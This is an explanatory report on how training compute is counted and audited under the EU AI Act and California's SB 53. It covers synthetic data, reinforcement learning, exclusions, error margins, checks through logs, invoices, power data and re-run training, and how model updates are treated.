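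Suppose another 70-billion-parameter model generated 15 trillion tokens, and the best tenth of them made up 1.5 trillion of Heron-2's 20 trillion training tokens. Generating all 15 trillion took 2 × 70 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² = 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Including this would bring Heron-2's total to 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the 8.4 × 10²⁴ in the filing would be too low.

Whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data is disputed. Erben and colleagues recommended leaving it out when the data is reusable, because generating the data doesn't update the model's parameters and a company that buys the same data would have nothing to count. But they acknowledged that a recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to include, and the Commission followed the recital. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that generating synthetic data took about 25% of the pre-training compute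 budget of Microsoft's phi-4, though it calls this a relatively extreme case. Much of that data came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published that model's size, so a developer in this position would have to guess the number of operations.

The annex has no separate rule for reinforcement learning. Weight updates clearly count. The model's attempts at its training tasks probably count too, since they are private data that it generates for its own training. Leaving them out could badly understate the total. Erben and colleagues cite AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating a move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on it took about 10¹¹, so counting only the weight updates would miss more than 99% of the compute.

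For language models, the share of compute used after pre-training varies widely. Erben and colleagues calculate about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for one stage of preference training on Tülu 405B, which is negligible compared with the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the original model. According to Epoch AI, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model.

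A developer that merges several models, or starts from existing weights, has to include the compute that trained them. If Heron-2's developer had started from an open model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it would have to add that compute, even though another company paid for it. (A company that modifies someone else's model also has to apply a separate one-third rule.) Merging models creates a risk of double counting. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, trains two specialised copies with another 10²⁴ FLOP each, and averages their weights. Erben and colleagues would count the shared base once, for a total of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding up the full training compute of each copy would count the base twice and give 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

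Erben and colleagues also wanted a more lenient rule than the Commission's for models built by combining others into a mixture of experts. Their rule would count only the compute used to train the largest model. For ten models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP each, the total would be 10²⁵ FLOP, whereas under the Commission's guidelines it appears to be 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues concede that a developer could use their rule to hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

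### What the developer may leave out

Besides repeated operations, the Commission lists several uses of compute that developers need not include. One is generating publicly accessible synthetic data, because it may be impossible to tell such data from other public data. Heron-2's developer could therefore arguably remove 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the total by publishing its 1.5 trillion synthetic tokens, without changing the model.

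The figure also excludes evaluations and red-teaming (attempts by testers to provoke harmful behaviour), since they measure the model without improving it. It excludes failed experiments whose results the developer discards, and exploratory runs whose only benefit is what people learn from them. DeepSeek likewise excludes earlier research and trial runs from its 2.788 million GPU hours. But if a developer starts training its model from the weights of an exploratory run, the compute for that run counts.

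Developers may also omit the training of reward models, which score another model's answers, and of parent models in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. The exemption covers only the parent's training, so running the parent to produce private training material probably still counts. DeepSeek used one of its R1 models in the post-training of DeepSeek-V3, but its table of hours has no separate entry for generating that material.

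Epoch AI objects that exclusions like these make the total a weaker guide to what a model can do. It cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. A low figure for a distilled model is therefore poor evidence of low capability. The Commission's approach is still easier to apply, because nobody knows how to divide a teacher model's training compute fairly among its students.

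### California's wording

SB 53's definition is much shorter. It covers the original training run and later modifications, but the statute has no formula, margin of error, or list of exclusions.

| Use of compute | Commission's guidelines, for the 10²⁵ threshold | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Count | Count |
| Reinforcement learning | Count, probably including the model's attempts | Count; no rule on attempts |
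| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Count | No specific rule |
| Merged or inherited weights | Count the compute that trained them | No specific rule |
| Public synthetic data | May leave out | No specific rule |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | May leave out | No specific rule |
| Exploratory runs and discarded experiments | May leave out | No specific rule |
| Training of reward models and of parents in distillation | May leave out | No specific rule |
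| Operations repeated to save memory | May leave out | No specific rule |

These differences could matter for a model near California's threshold of 10²⁶. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for training and 2 × 10²⁵ to generate private synthetic data. Its figure for the Commission is 1.1 × 10²⁶. In California, it could argue that generating data is preparation rather than part of the training run, which would leave it below the threshold. Repeated operations could instead make the Californian figure higher than the EU one, because "operations" read literally might include them. A developer therefore can't safely use the figure from one jurisdiction in the other.

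### The 30% margin

Under the guidelines, the estimate must be, in the developer's best judgement, "accurate within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". The developer must also document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. A notification should give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵.

The margin is a share of the reported number, not of the true one. If a developer reports 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true value could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵, which includes values on both sides of the EU threshold. The true value could be above the threshold for any reported figure over about 7.7 × 10²⁴ (10²⁵ divided by 1.3), and below it for any reported figure up to about 1.4 × 10²⁵.

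The duty to notify depends on the estimate itself, not the top of its range, so a developer with an honest estimate of 8.0 × 10²⁴ need not notify. The Commission still expects the developer to monitor its actual and expected compute, during and after training, in case the total crosses the threshold.

The Commission allows a 30% margin because precise estimates can be hard to obtain, especially before training ends. A developer that already has a better number doesn't have that difficulty. If its best estimate is 1.04 × 10²⁵, it shouldn't report 8.0 × 10²⁴, even though that figure is accurate within 30%. An auditor should ask for the developer's central estimate and its range, and compare both with the filing.

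### Two honest figures for one run

Suppose a company trained a model with DeepSeek-V3's design on 44.4 trillion tokens, three times as many as DeepSeek-V3 used. One engineer uses 6*PD* and gets 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the company has no duty to notify. Another uses the 250 billion operations per token that Zhao and colleagues reported and gets 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the company must notify. A third works from the chip-hours, using the utilisation that includes the full attention grid, and gets 1.2 × 10²⁵. None of the engineers has miscounted, and their figures are within 30% of each other.

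The two estimates that Erben and colleagues wanted developers to report could settle such cases. The regulator would compare their geometric mean (the square root of their product) with the threshold. For 23 models with enough published data, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. In the example, the first and third engineers' results have a geometric mean of 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the company would have to notify. The Commission instead let developers choose the method, which makes reporting simpler but allows a developer near the threshold to pick a method that puts its figure below it.

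A developer that close to the threshold should use the more detailed count, because it knows that 6*PD* omits part of the work. It should also show the calculation in a form that someone else can repeat:

- the law and counting rule that the figure follows
- active parameters and tokens for each stage of training
- chips, hours, peak speed and number format
- utilisation, how the developer measured it, and whether it includes repeated operations
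- compute for synthetic data, reinforcement learning and inherited weights
- anything the developer left out, with a rough amount

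## Checking a training compute figure

Anyone can repeat the calculation behind Heron-2's filing, which gets 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP from 70 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens. Checking whether the developer really trained on 20 trillion tokens, or ran 4,096 chips for 60 days, is much harder. Outsiders have to infer these inputs from public information. An auditor with access to the company can compare its records with each other and with those of its cloud and power suppliers.

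### Estimates from outside the company

Many researchers take training compute figures from Epoch AI's public database of AI models. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, papers often don't clearly report a model's compute, size or training data, so Epoch estimates them and records its confidence in each estimate. Its three main grades are "confident", "likely" and "speculative", which mean that the estimate should have a 90% probability of being within a factor of 3, 10 or 30 of the truth, respectively. For a "confident" estimate of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that range runs from about 7 × 10²⁵ to 6 × 10²⁶, so the true figure could be on either side of California's threshold.

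The method depends on which facts are public. If the developer has disclosed how many chips it used and for how long, an outsider only has to guess the utilisation. Otherwise, the outsider can start from the reported cost of the run, or compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known.

The cost of a training run is a rough guide to its compute because outsiders rarely know what the developer paid per chip, since developers usually own their chips or have private rental deals. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) finds that cost estimates based on cloud rental prices are, on average, about twice as large as its detailed estimates. Suppose a newspaper reports that a training run cost $100 million. At $2 an hour for an H100, that buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. If the developer actually paid $1 an hour,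 the run used 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A company's total spending is even weaker evidence of one model's training compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026. At $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, that would pay for about 70 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, but the total also covers serving customers and running experiments.

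Estimates of training compute from test scores assume that the developer needed about as much compute as others did for a model of the same quality. If its training method needs only a third as much, the estimate will be three times the true figure. The overestimate is therefore largest for the developers that have improved their methods most, and they probably include the ones a regulator cares about.

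### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, adds that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has since clarified the figure includes post-training.

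In the same thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov compared the statement with an earlier guess of his own, that Anthropic had initially trained its Claude Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The guess relied partly on the price of the models' answers and Anthropic's profit margin on them, which together suggest what an answer costs to produce. A larger model costs more to run, but so does a smaller one on poorly used chips. Nesov had assumed that the chips serving customers achieved 60–70% of their potential. After the statement, he lowered this to perhaps 40%, which implies a smaller model, and changed several other assumptions:

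| Assumption about Opus 4 models | Original guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Size of the cluster, in H100s | About 50,000 | About 25,000 |
| Compute from 6*PD* | 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The last row applies the usual formula to Nesov's numbers. Because he sets the number of tokens as a multiple of the model's size, compute grows with the square of that size. Making the model about 30% smaller therefore halves the compute, and halving the tokens per parameter reduces it to a quarter. The hardware figures give the same reduction, since half as many chips working at half the speed perform a quarter of the operations in the same time.

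The original guess was about four times too high if the revised one is right. However, Nesov chose the new assumptions to fit Anthropic's statement, so the revised figure doesn't independently confirm it. The statement also gives a ceiling for most models without identifying them, so it can't be used to calculate the average error of the public estimates. Nesov thinks that some Opus models were below 10²⁶ and that the larger Mythos and Fable models probably weren't.

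Anthropic's statement is itself a declaration. Outsiders could test it far better with a chip-hour total for one named model than with the ceiling.

### What this means for a threshold of 10²⁶

Some consequences seem to follow for the state laws with this threshold. These are inferences from the statutes' wording, and no court or agency has confirmed them.

Anthropic would remain a frontier developer under SB 53 if it had trained at least one model with more than 10²⁶ operations, which is possible given the word "most". But the duty to publish a transparency report applies to each new frontier model, so a report on a Claude model below the threshold would presumably be voluntary. A competitor that built equally capable models with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and never trained anything larger, would be outside the California, New York and Illinois laws altogether, though well above the EU's threshold.

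Updates could push a model over California's compute threshold, because the state adds the compute used for later modifications to that of the original training run. If a developer trained a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then continued training it with another 3 × 10²⁵, the updated model would be covered even though neither stage was large enough alone. An auditor therefore has to know which earlier model a new one started from.

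Regulators can't enforce such a threshold using outside estimates. If California's attorney general had relied on the figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for an Opus 4 model, the state might have accused Anthropic over a model trained with a quarter of that compute. An estimate can still justify asking for records, especially when it is ten times the threshold.

People have usually worried that fixed thresholds will catch too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have passed 10²⁶. Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to handle many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. Anthropic's statement suggests that a fixed threshold can also miss some of the most capable models, and raising it would make it miss more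 of them. Heim and Koessler recommend updating thresholds and combining them with other measures, which seems a better response to both problems.

California could do so in the review of its definitions that the Department of Technology must finish by 1 January 2027. The department has to consider both outside verification and whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them. A compute threshold does fairly well on the second, since developers plan their large runs. Public comments closed on 1 June 2026, six months before Anthropic's statement, so they couldn't have considered it.

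A separate state report from November recommends baseline standards for all AI companies and independent verification at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Applying standards to all companies would make the threshold less important. California has also recently enacted SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. These organisations and auditors could check compute figures if another law gave them access to the records.

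### Records that an auditor can request

An auditor inside the company can check records instead of guessing. Each record below limits what the developer can plausibly claim in the others.

| Record | Who produces it | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job logs | The developer's scheduling software | Which program ran on which chips, and when | Whether someone deleted or relabelled a job |
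| Cloud invoices, or purchase records for chips | The cloud company or the seller | How many chip-hours the developer paid for or could have used | What the chips did |
| Power data | The data centre or the electricity company | Roughly how long and how hard the chips worked | Which model they worked on |
| Saved checkpoints | The developer | How far training had got by a given date | Compute outside the run, such as for synthetic data |

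Suppose Heron-2's developer trained it for 90 days and deleted the last 30 days from its job logs. The logs would show 5.9 million chip-hours, but the cloud company's invoice would show 8.8 million. If the developer claimed that the other 2.9 million went to a different project, the auditor would ask for that project's logs, code and results.

An auditor can also check the figure against the electricity bill. If each H100 and its share of the server draws 1.4 kilowatts, 4,096 of them draw 5.7 megawatts. The data centre also uses power for cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI cites an average ratio of 1.14 between total power and the power used by the computers at specialised AI sites in 2023, which would bring the total to about 6.5 megawatts. The site would then use 9.4 gigawatt-hours over 60 days, or 14.1 over 90 days. But at the average ratio for all data centres, 1.43, a 60-day run would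 use 11.8 gigawatt-hours. Because the total depends so much on this ratio, the auditor should ask for readings from a meter that covers only the computers.

A developer could also understate the number of tokens while reporting the chip-hours accurately. If Heron-2 was trained on 30 trillion tokens in 60 days, its training compute was 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its chips achieved 60% utilisation. If the developer declared 20 trillion tokens, the implied utilisation would be 40%. Both values are within the usual range, so the invoice and job log would not reveal the understatement, and the power data might not either.

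In that case, the auditor can have the developer run the original training program for an hour on the same type and number of chips. Reading 20 trillion tokens in 60 days requires an average of 3.9 million tokens a second, and reading 30 trillion requires 5.8 million. If the program reaches 5.8 million in the test, the developer has to explain why the real run was so much slower. Breakdowns might account for some of the difference, but they would appear in the logs. Training software also commonly saves a step count with each checkpoint, which the auditor can multiply by the number of tokens per step to get the total number of tokens read.

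The auditor should get invoices and power data directly from the companies that issued them, because a developer willing to falsify its logs could also edit a copy of an invoice. If the developer owns its chips and data centre, it produces most of these records itself, and the main outside evidence is its purchase records and electricity bill. These give only a loose upper limit on the compute.

### Compute accounting

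Compute accounting means adding up all recorded uses of a set of chips and comparing the sum with what the chips could have done. It extends the audit from one training run to everything else on the same machines. Suppose the developer had its 4,096 chips for a quarter of 92 days, which gives 9.04 million chip-hours, and its records show these uses:

| Use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Heron-2's declared training run | 5.90 |
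| Discarded experiments | 0.80 |
| Idle time and repairs | 0.60 |
| Evaluations | 0.35 |
| No record | 1.39 |
| Total | 9.04 |

At 40% utilisation, the unrecorded 1.39 million chip-hours could have performed about 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If all of it went into Heron-2, the model's total would be 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the EU threshold. The auditor can calculate in advance how large a gap would matter. Heron-2's declared figure is 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP below the threshold, which corresponds to 1.12 million chip-hours, so a gap of 0.1 million could not bring the total up to the threshold.

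The auditor also needs to check the recorded hours, because a developer can hide other work inside a declared job. Suppose Heron-2's training program runs at 50% utilisation but the developer declares 40%. The run then needs only 4.72 million of the 5.9 million recorded chip-hours, and the other 1.18 million could go to another job while the declared compute still matched the recorded hours. The auditor therefore has to estimate how fast the program could have run, and not only how long it ran.

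*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of the research institute RAND and colleagues, sets out the most detailed scheme for such checks. It covers agreements between states that may be determined to cheat, and projects that use thousands of chips for several months. It divides the problem into declared and undeclared uses of compute. For declared uses, inspectors verify that models and their outputs were produced as claimed, and that the models, data and code have the required properties. For undeclared uses, they verify that known data centres have no unexplained activity and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

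The scheme has six layers, each of which is meant to be able to verify compliance largely on its own:

| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Technical problems nobody has solved; suppliers that one side may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware near the chips |
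| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar sensors show how much the chips did, while trusted computers repeat parts of the declared work | Needs separate trusted computers, and a way to detect faked code and data |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between staff members' accounts | Some people can lie without detection |
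| Intelligence work | Agencies gather their own evidence | Other parties can't easily check it |

The layers are useful together because they fail for different reasons. A stolen signing key could defeat the chips' own logs, but it would not change a power meter's reading or stop an engineer from reporting what they know. Baker and colleagues think the three layers based on people could give some assurance with relatively little preparation. They expect a state could get round the technical layers until research and infrastructure improve substantially.

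An ordinary regulator has an easier task than a treaty inspector because it can enter a company's premises under national law and punish the company for refusing. The people who schedule chips and manage cloud contracts would be especially useful to interview. If three of them separately said a run lasted about 60 days, the developer would have had to coordinate their accounts to hide a 90-day run. Baker and colleagues also note that inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors do, or the rules can make refusal itself a violation.

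### Regular compute disclosures

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute between activities. These Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures are mainly meant to show that a company has slowed its work on more capable models, but they would also give an auditor much of the information needed for compute accounting.

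The company first logs every job on its chips in a database. Each entry records the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or customer responsible. Research jobs also need pointers to their code and datasets, and to any other jobs or AI agents they started. When an auditor checks a training compute figure, these pointers would help trace a training run back to the jobs that produced its synthetic data.

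Next, the company converts the hours on different chips to a common unit, such as H100-hours, and uses AI and human reviewers to classify the jobs, mainly by whether they helped make models more capable. In the proposal's example, 64% of a company's compute goes to research that makes models more capable, 19% to serving customers, 4% to filters against misuse, 4% to other research and 7% to idle chips. The remaining 2% serves customers in conversations that the company later uses for training.

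The company then publishes the result, for example every two weeks. The disclosure includes the conversion rates between chips, the method, any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve, and an estimate of the error. It also describes a sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company classed as not improving capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. A third-party auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include these disclosures in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, and later move them to financial filings or another channel with stronger penalties. They expect a chief executive and board who could be liable for a false disclosure to check it carefully themselves.

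Deciding which compute to count requires judgement. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer to count too much as capabilities work rather than too little, because companies have an incentive to relabel it. They also treat jobs that use little compute as negligible. An auditor checking an EU filing faces a similar problem with the evaluations and exploratory runs that the Commission lets developers leave out. A random sample of the excluded jobs would work well here. If 10% of the excluded compute should have counted, a sample of 30 jobs, drawn with probability proportional to compute, would include at least one mislabelled job about 96% of the time.

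Dean and Larsen estimate that measures beyond the basic scheme could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong incentives to cheat. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail, so a trial would need to confirm the 6% figure.

A company could still hide a model within an error of 6%. The equivalent of 100,000 H100s running all year at 40% utilisation performs about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the error is a share of that total, 6% is 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below California's threshold but more than seven times the EU's.

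The proposed log would also need two additions before it could support a compute filing. It records which model served a customer, but not which model a research job helped to train. It also counts chip-hours rather than operations, so the auditor would need the utilisation of each large run to estimate its operations.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the company's compute allocation as one of three measures for the public to follow. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor such measures, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

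### Repeating parts of the training

Logs and invoices describe a training run but do not show that it produced the declared weights. To check this, an auditor can repeat part of the run, using a method Jia and colleagues proposed in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). During training, the developer saves regular checkpoints, the order of the training data and the settings. The auditor loads one checkpoint, repeats the training steps up to the next, and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. To save time, Jia and colleagues checked only the steps in which the weights had changed most.

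If Heron-2's developer saved 1,000 checkpoints at equal intervals, the auditor could rerun ten of the intervals with 1% of the original compute, or 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. This would take 512 H100s about five days. Storing the checkpoints would be a burden. Each would take up about a terabyte, because resuming training requires more than the weights, so all 1,000 would take up about a petabyte.

The weights from repeated training rarely match the originals exactly because machines round numbers differently, so the auditor has to accept small discrepancies. Rui Zhang and colleagues (2022) exploited this tolerance to create false transcripts that passed the check with less work than real training. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), Congyu Fang, Jia and others found attacks that needed less computation, and concluded that nobody could make the method provably robust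 without a better understanding of how training works.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud responded with another test in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and part of this advantage then fades. If the transcript is accurate, the later of two checkpoints should show this temporary advantage on the documents listed between them. Their tests caught all the attacks published by then.

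Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) tried to remove the tolerance instead. They had the trainer calculate at higher precision than needed, round the results and record the close rounding decisions, so that a second computer could reproduce the training exactly, even with a different type of graphics chip. They demonstrated this on models of up to 117 million parameters, about one six-hundredth of Heron-2's size. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-running as an open problem.

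A valid transcript would make it hard to understate the compute used in the main run. The developer would need a chain of checkpoints that led from random starting weights to the final model in fewer steps than the real run took, and every step would have to be reproducible. But the auditor has to verify that the starting weights were random, since otherwise the chain could begin with an already trained model. A transcript also doesn't cover compute used outside the chain. If another model generated Heron-2's private synthetic data, the transcript would include the text but not the 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to generate it.

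### Chips that sign records of their own use

The records could come from the chips instead of the developer's software. In the simplest version, each chip would count its hours or operations and regularly sign the total with a key that the developer can't copy. An auditor would add up the totals for all 4,096 chips and notice if any chip was missing. The sum would include operations that the chips repeated to save memory, so the auditor would have to subtract these before comparing it with an EU filing.

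A counter doesn't show which model a chip was training. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes that chips save hashes of the weights at random times, and that inspectors check whether each hash fits a training transcript from the developer. A hash that fits none suggests that the chip was also working on something undeclared. This check links the chips' records to the re-running described above, so a developer that faked a transcript would have to make it match weights that had really been on the chips.

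Many AI chips already have some of the necessary security features, because customers want them for ordinary cybersecurity. Baker and colleagues identify harder steps that remain, such as working out which program a chip is running and on which model when the developer tries to disguise them, and checking that a finished chip matches its published design. Chips without adequate protection might need replacing. So a regulator shouldn't plan to receive signed totals for current models, though it could ask developers to test producing them on a small cluster.

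### Undeclared training runs

All the evidence described so far works best when the developer has declared a run, because the auditor then knows which logs to request, which checkpoints to reproduce and which result to expect. To establish that the developer did no other large run, the auditor would have to account for every chip the developer could have used, including chips it never mentioned.

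Auditors can check a training compute figure at known data centres mainly through compute accounting. If 98% of the chip-hours have a verified use, any hidden run there used at most the other 2%. The auditor can then state a limit, such as "no more than 5 × 10²³ FLOP unaccounted for at these two sites between January and June", but can't extend it to the whole company without a complete list of sites.

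Finding the other sites is harder, because a developer could rent chips through a subsidiary or use another company's cluster. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so most of it is probably elsewhere. Cloud companies' customer records, chip sales, large electricity connections and satellite images can help locate these sites, but they don't show what the chips calculated.

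Smaller training runs are easier to hide. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,500 H100s for 90 days and would draw around 52 megawatts, under the assumptions used for Heron-2. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP spread over a year takes only about 800 H100s, or 100 servers, and 1.3 megawatts. The scheme by Baker and colleagues is designed for thousands of chips, so it might miss a model above the EU's threshold.

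More efficient training makes this problem worse. backslashN called Anthropic's statement bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because small clusters outside them might soon be able to produce dangerous models. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and methods discovered since are three times as efficient, a secret project that knew those methods would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. But another threefold improvement would cut this to about 11,000 H100s for 90 days, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller sites.

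## Handling changes made after the declaration

Suppose a regulator finishes checking Heron-2's identity and compute figure by the end of June. In July, the developer trains the model further, edits the system prompt and moves "heron-latest" to the new version. Whether the developer has to declare any of these changes depends on what the law treats as the same model, which differs between the EU and California.

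### One legal model in the EU

The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run and to include any later development by or on behalf of the developer, before or after release. The Commission chose this broad definition because techniques such as distillation, rounding and merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

Heron-2, Heron-2.1 and Heron-2 Code are therefore one model in EU law if they all descend from the same pre-training run. Heron-3 is a new model if the developer pre-trained it afresh. An outsider can't tell from names alone whether, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 came from a new pre-training run or from further training of Fable 5. An auditor should ask which pre-training run each named version descends from and add the answer to that version's identity record.

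A new version of Heron-2 needs no new file, but the developer has to keep the existing one up to date, including the technical documentation for the authorities and the information for companies that build on the model. The developer's copyright policy applies to any new training data, and the public summary of training data may need updating. For a model with systemic risk, the developer also has to keep assessing the risks, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. The guidelines don't specify a number of days for updating the documentation after a change, so an auditor who asks for the file in August might receive one that accurately describes the June version rather than the current one.

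The compute figure can also go out of date, so the Commission expects developers to keep monitoring it. If Heron-2's developer adds 3 × 10²³ FLOP of training every month, the total reaches 9.9 × 10²⁴ after five months and 1.02 × 10²⁵ after six. A developer that decides in July to make all six updates knows then that the model will cross the threshold, so its two weeks to notify the Commission start in July.

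The provider might object that Heron-2 was already on sale, while a recital of the AI Act describes the cumulative figure as covering work to improve a model "prior to deployment". That argument looks weak, because each update comes before the deployment of the version that contains it and, under the guidelines, monitoring should cover the whole lifecycle. But only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

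A developer may persuade the Commission that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. The developer has to notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially, or if it learns that the decision rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse the decision.

Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act, and the guidelines extend this to the model's entire lifecycle. Under the broad definition, a version released in 2026 could arguably benefit from the later date if it descends from a pre-training run whose first model went on sale in 2024. This gives developers a reason to describe a new release as an update, so auditors have reason to ask for the training records.

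### "Substantially modified" in California

SB 53 requires a separate transparency report for each "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. The statute's list of definitions, as reproduced by AGORA, doesn't include that term.

Large frontier developers must describe in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. One company might issue a new report after a ten-point rise on any test of dangerous capabilities, and another only after a new pre-training run. The statute sets no minimum standard, so both descriptions would seem to satisfy it, although the second company would publish far fewer reports.

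The published test still partly binds a large developer, which risks a civil penalty if it doesn't follow its own framework. If it materially changes the framework, it has to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. An auditor can therefore look up which test applied on the day of an update. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports for substantially modified models, but they don't have to publish a test.

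The yearly review by California's Department of Technology is unlikely to define "substantial modification" for SB 53, because it covers only the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". AB 2013, a California law on documenting training data, also applies to a "substantial modification", according to the bill text published by CalMatters. It defines the term as an update that materially changes a system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. A court might borrow this definition, but SB 53 doesn't refer to it.

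Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53*, a law firm guide, advises developers to define the term in their internal policies and suggests fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and structural changes as triggers. It also recommends keeping a public record of reports with revision dates and a version history. The advice is sensible, but all three suggested triggers are changes to the model itself. A developer that relaxes a filter can therefore argue that the frontier model is unchanged and no report is due, even though users can now get answers they couldn't get before. The EU's rules cover such a change better, at least for models with systemic risk, because the risk assessment is continuous and the documentation describes the software around the model.

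### Modifying someone else's model

In the EU, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, stresses that this threshold applies only to downstream companies. Heron-2's own developer could double the model's training compute and still have the same model, and would have only one file to update.

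If the original model took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit for a modifier is 2 × 10²⁵. A company that uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for further training stays well below that and doesn't become a provider.

Often the original developer hasn't published its figure. If the modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines replace it with the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, the limit becomes a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same modification of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP now exceeds the limit, so the company becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk, with all the further duties. Its status for the same work therefore depends on whether the original developer disclosed its compute figure.

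The effect is larger for models below the systemic-risk threshold, because the replacement is then a third of 10²³ FLOP:

| Original model | Original figure | Limit for the modifier | Limit as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk, 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Known | 2 × 10²⁵ | 33% |
| Systemic risk, 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 5.6% |
| Heron-2, 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Known | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
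| Heron-2, 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | 0.4% |

A modifier should therefore try to estimate the original figure before accepting the lower limit. Suppose its best estimate is 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The true limit is then between 6.7 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A modification of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is below that range, so the company can reasonably rely on the estimate if it keeps the calculation. A modification of 10²⁵ FLOP falls within the range, so the company would do better to ask the original developer.

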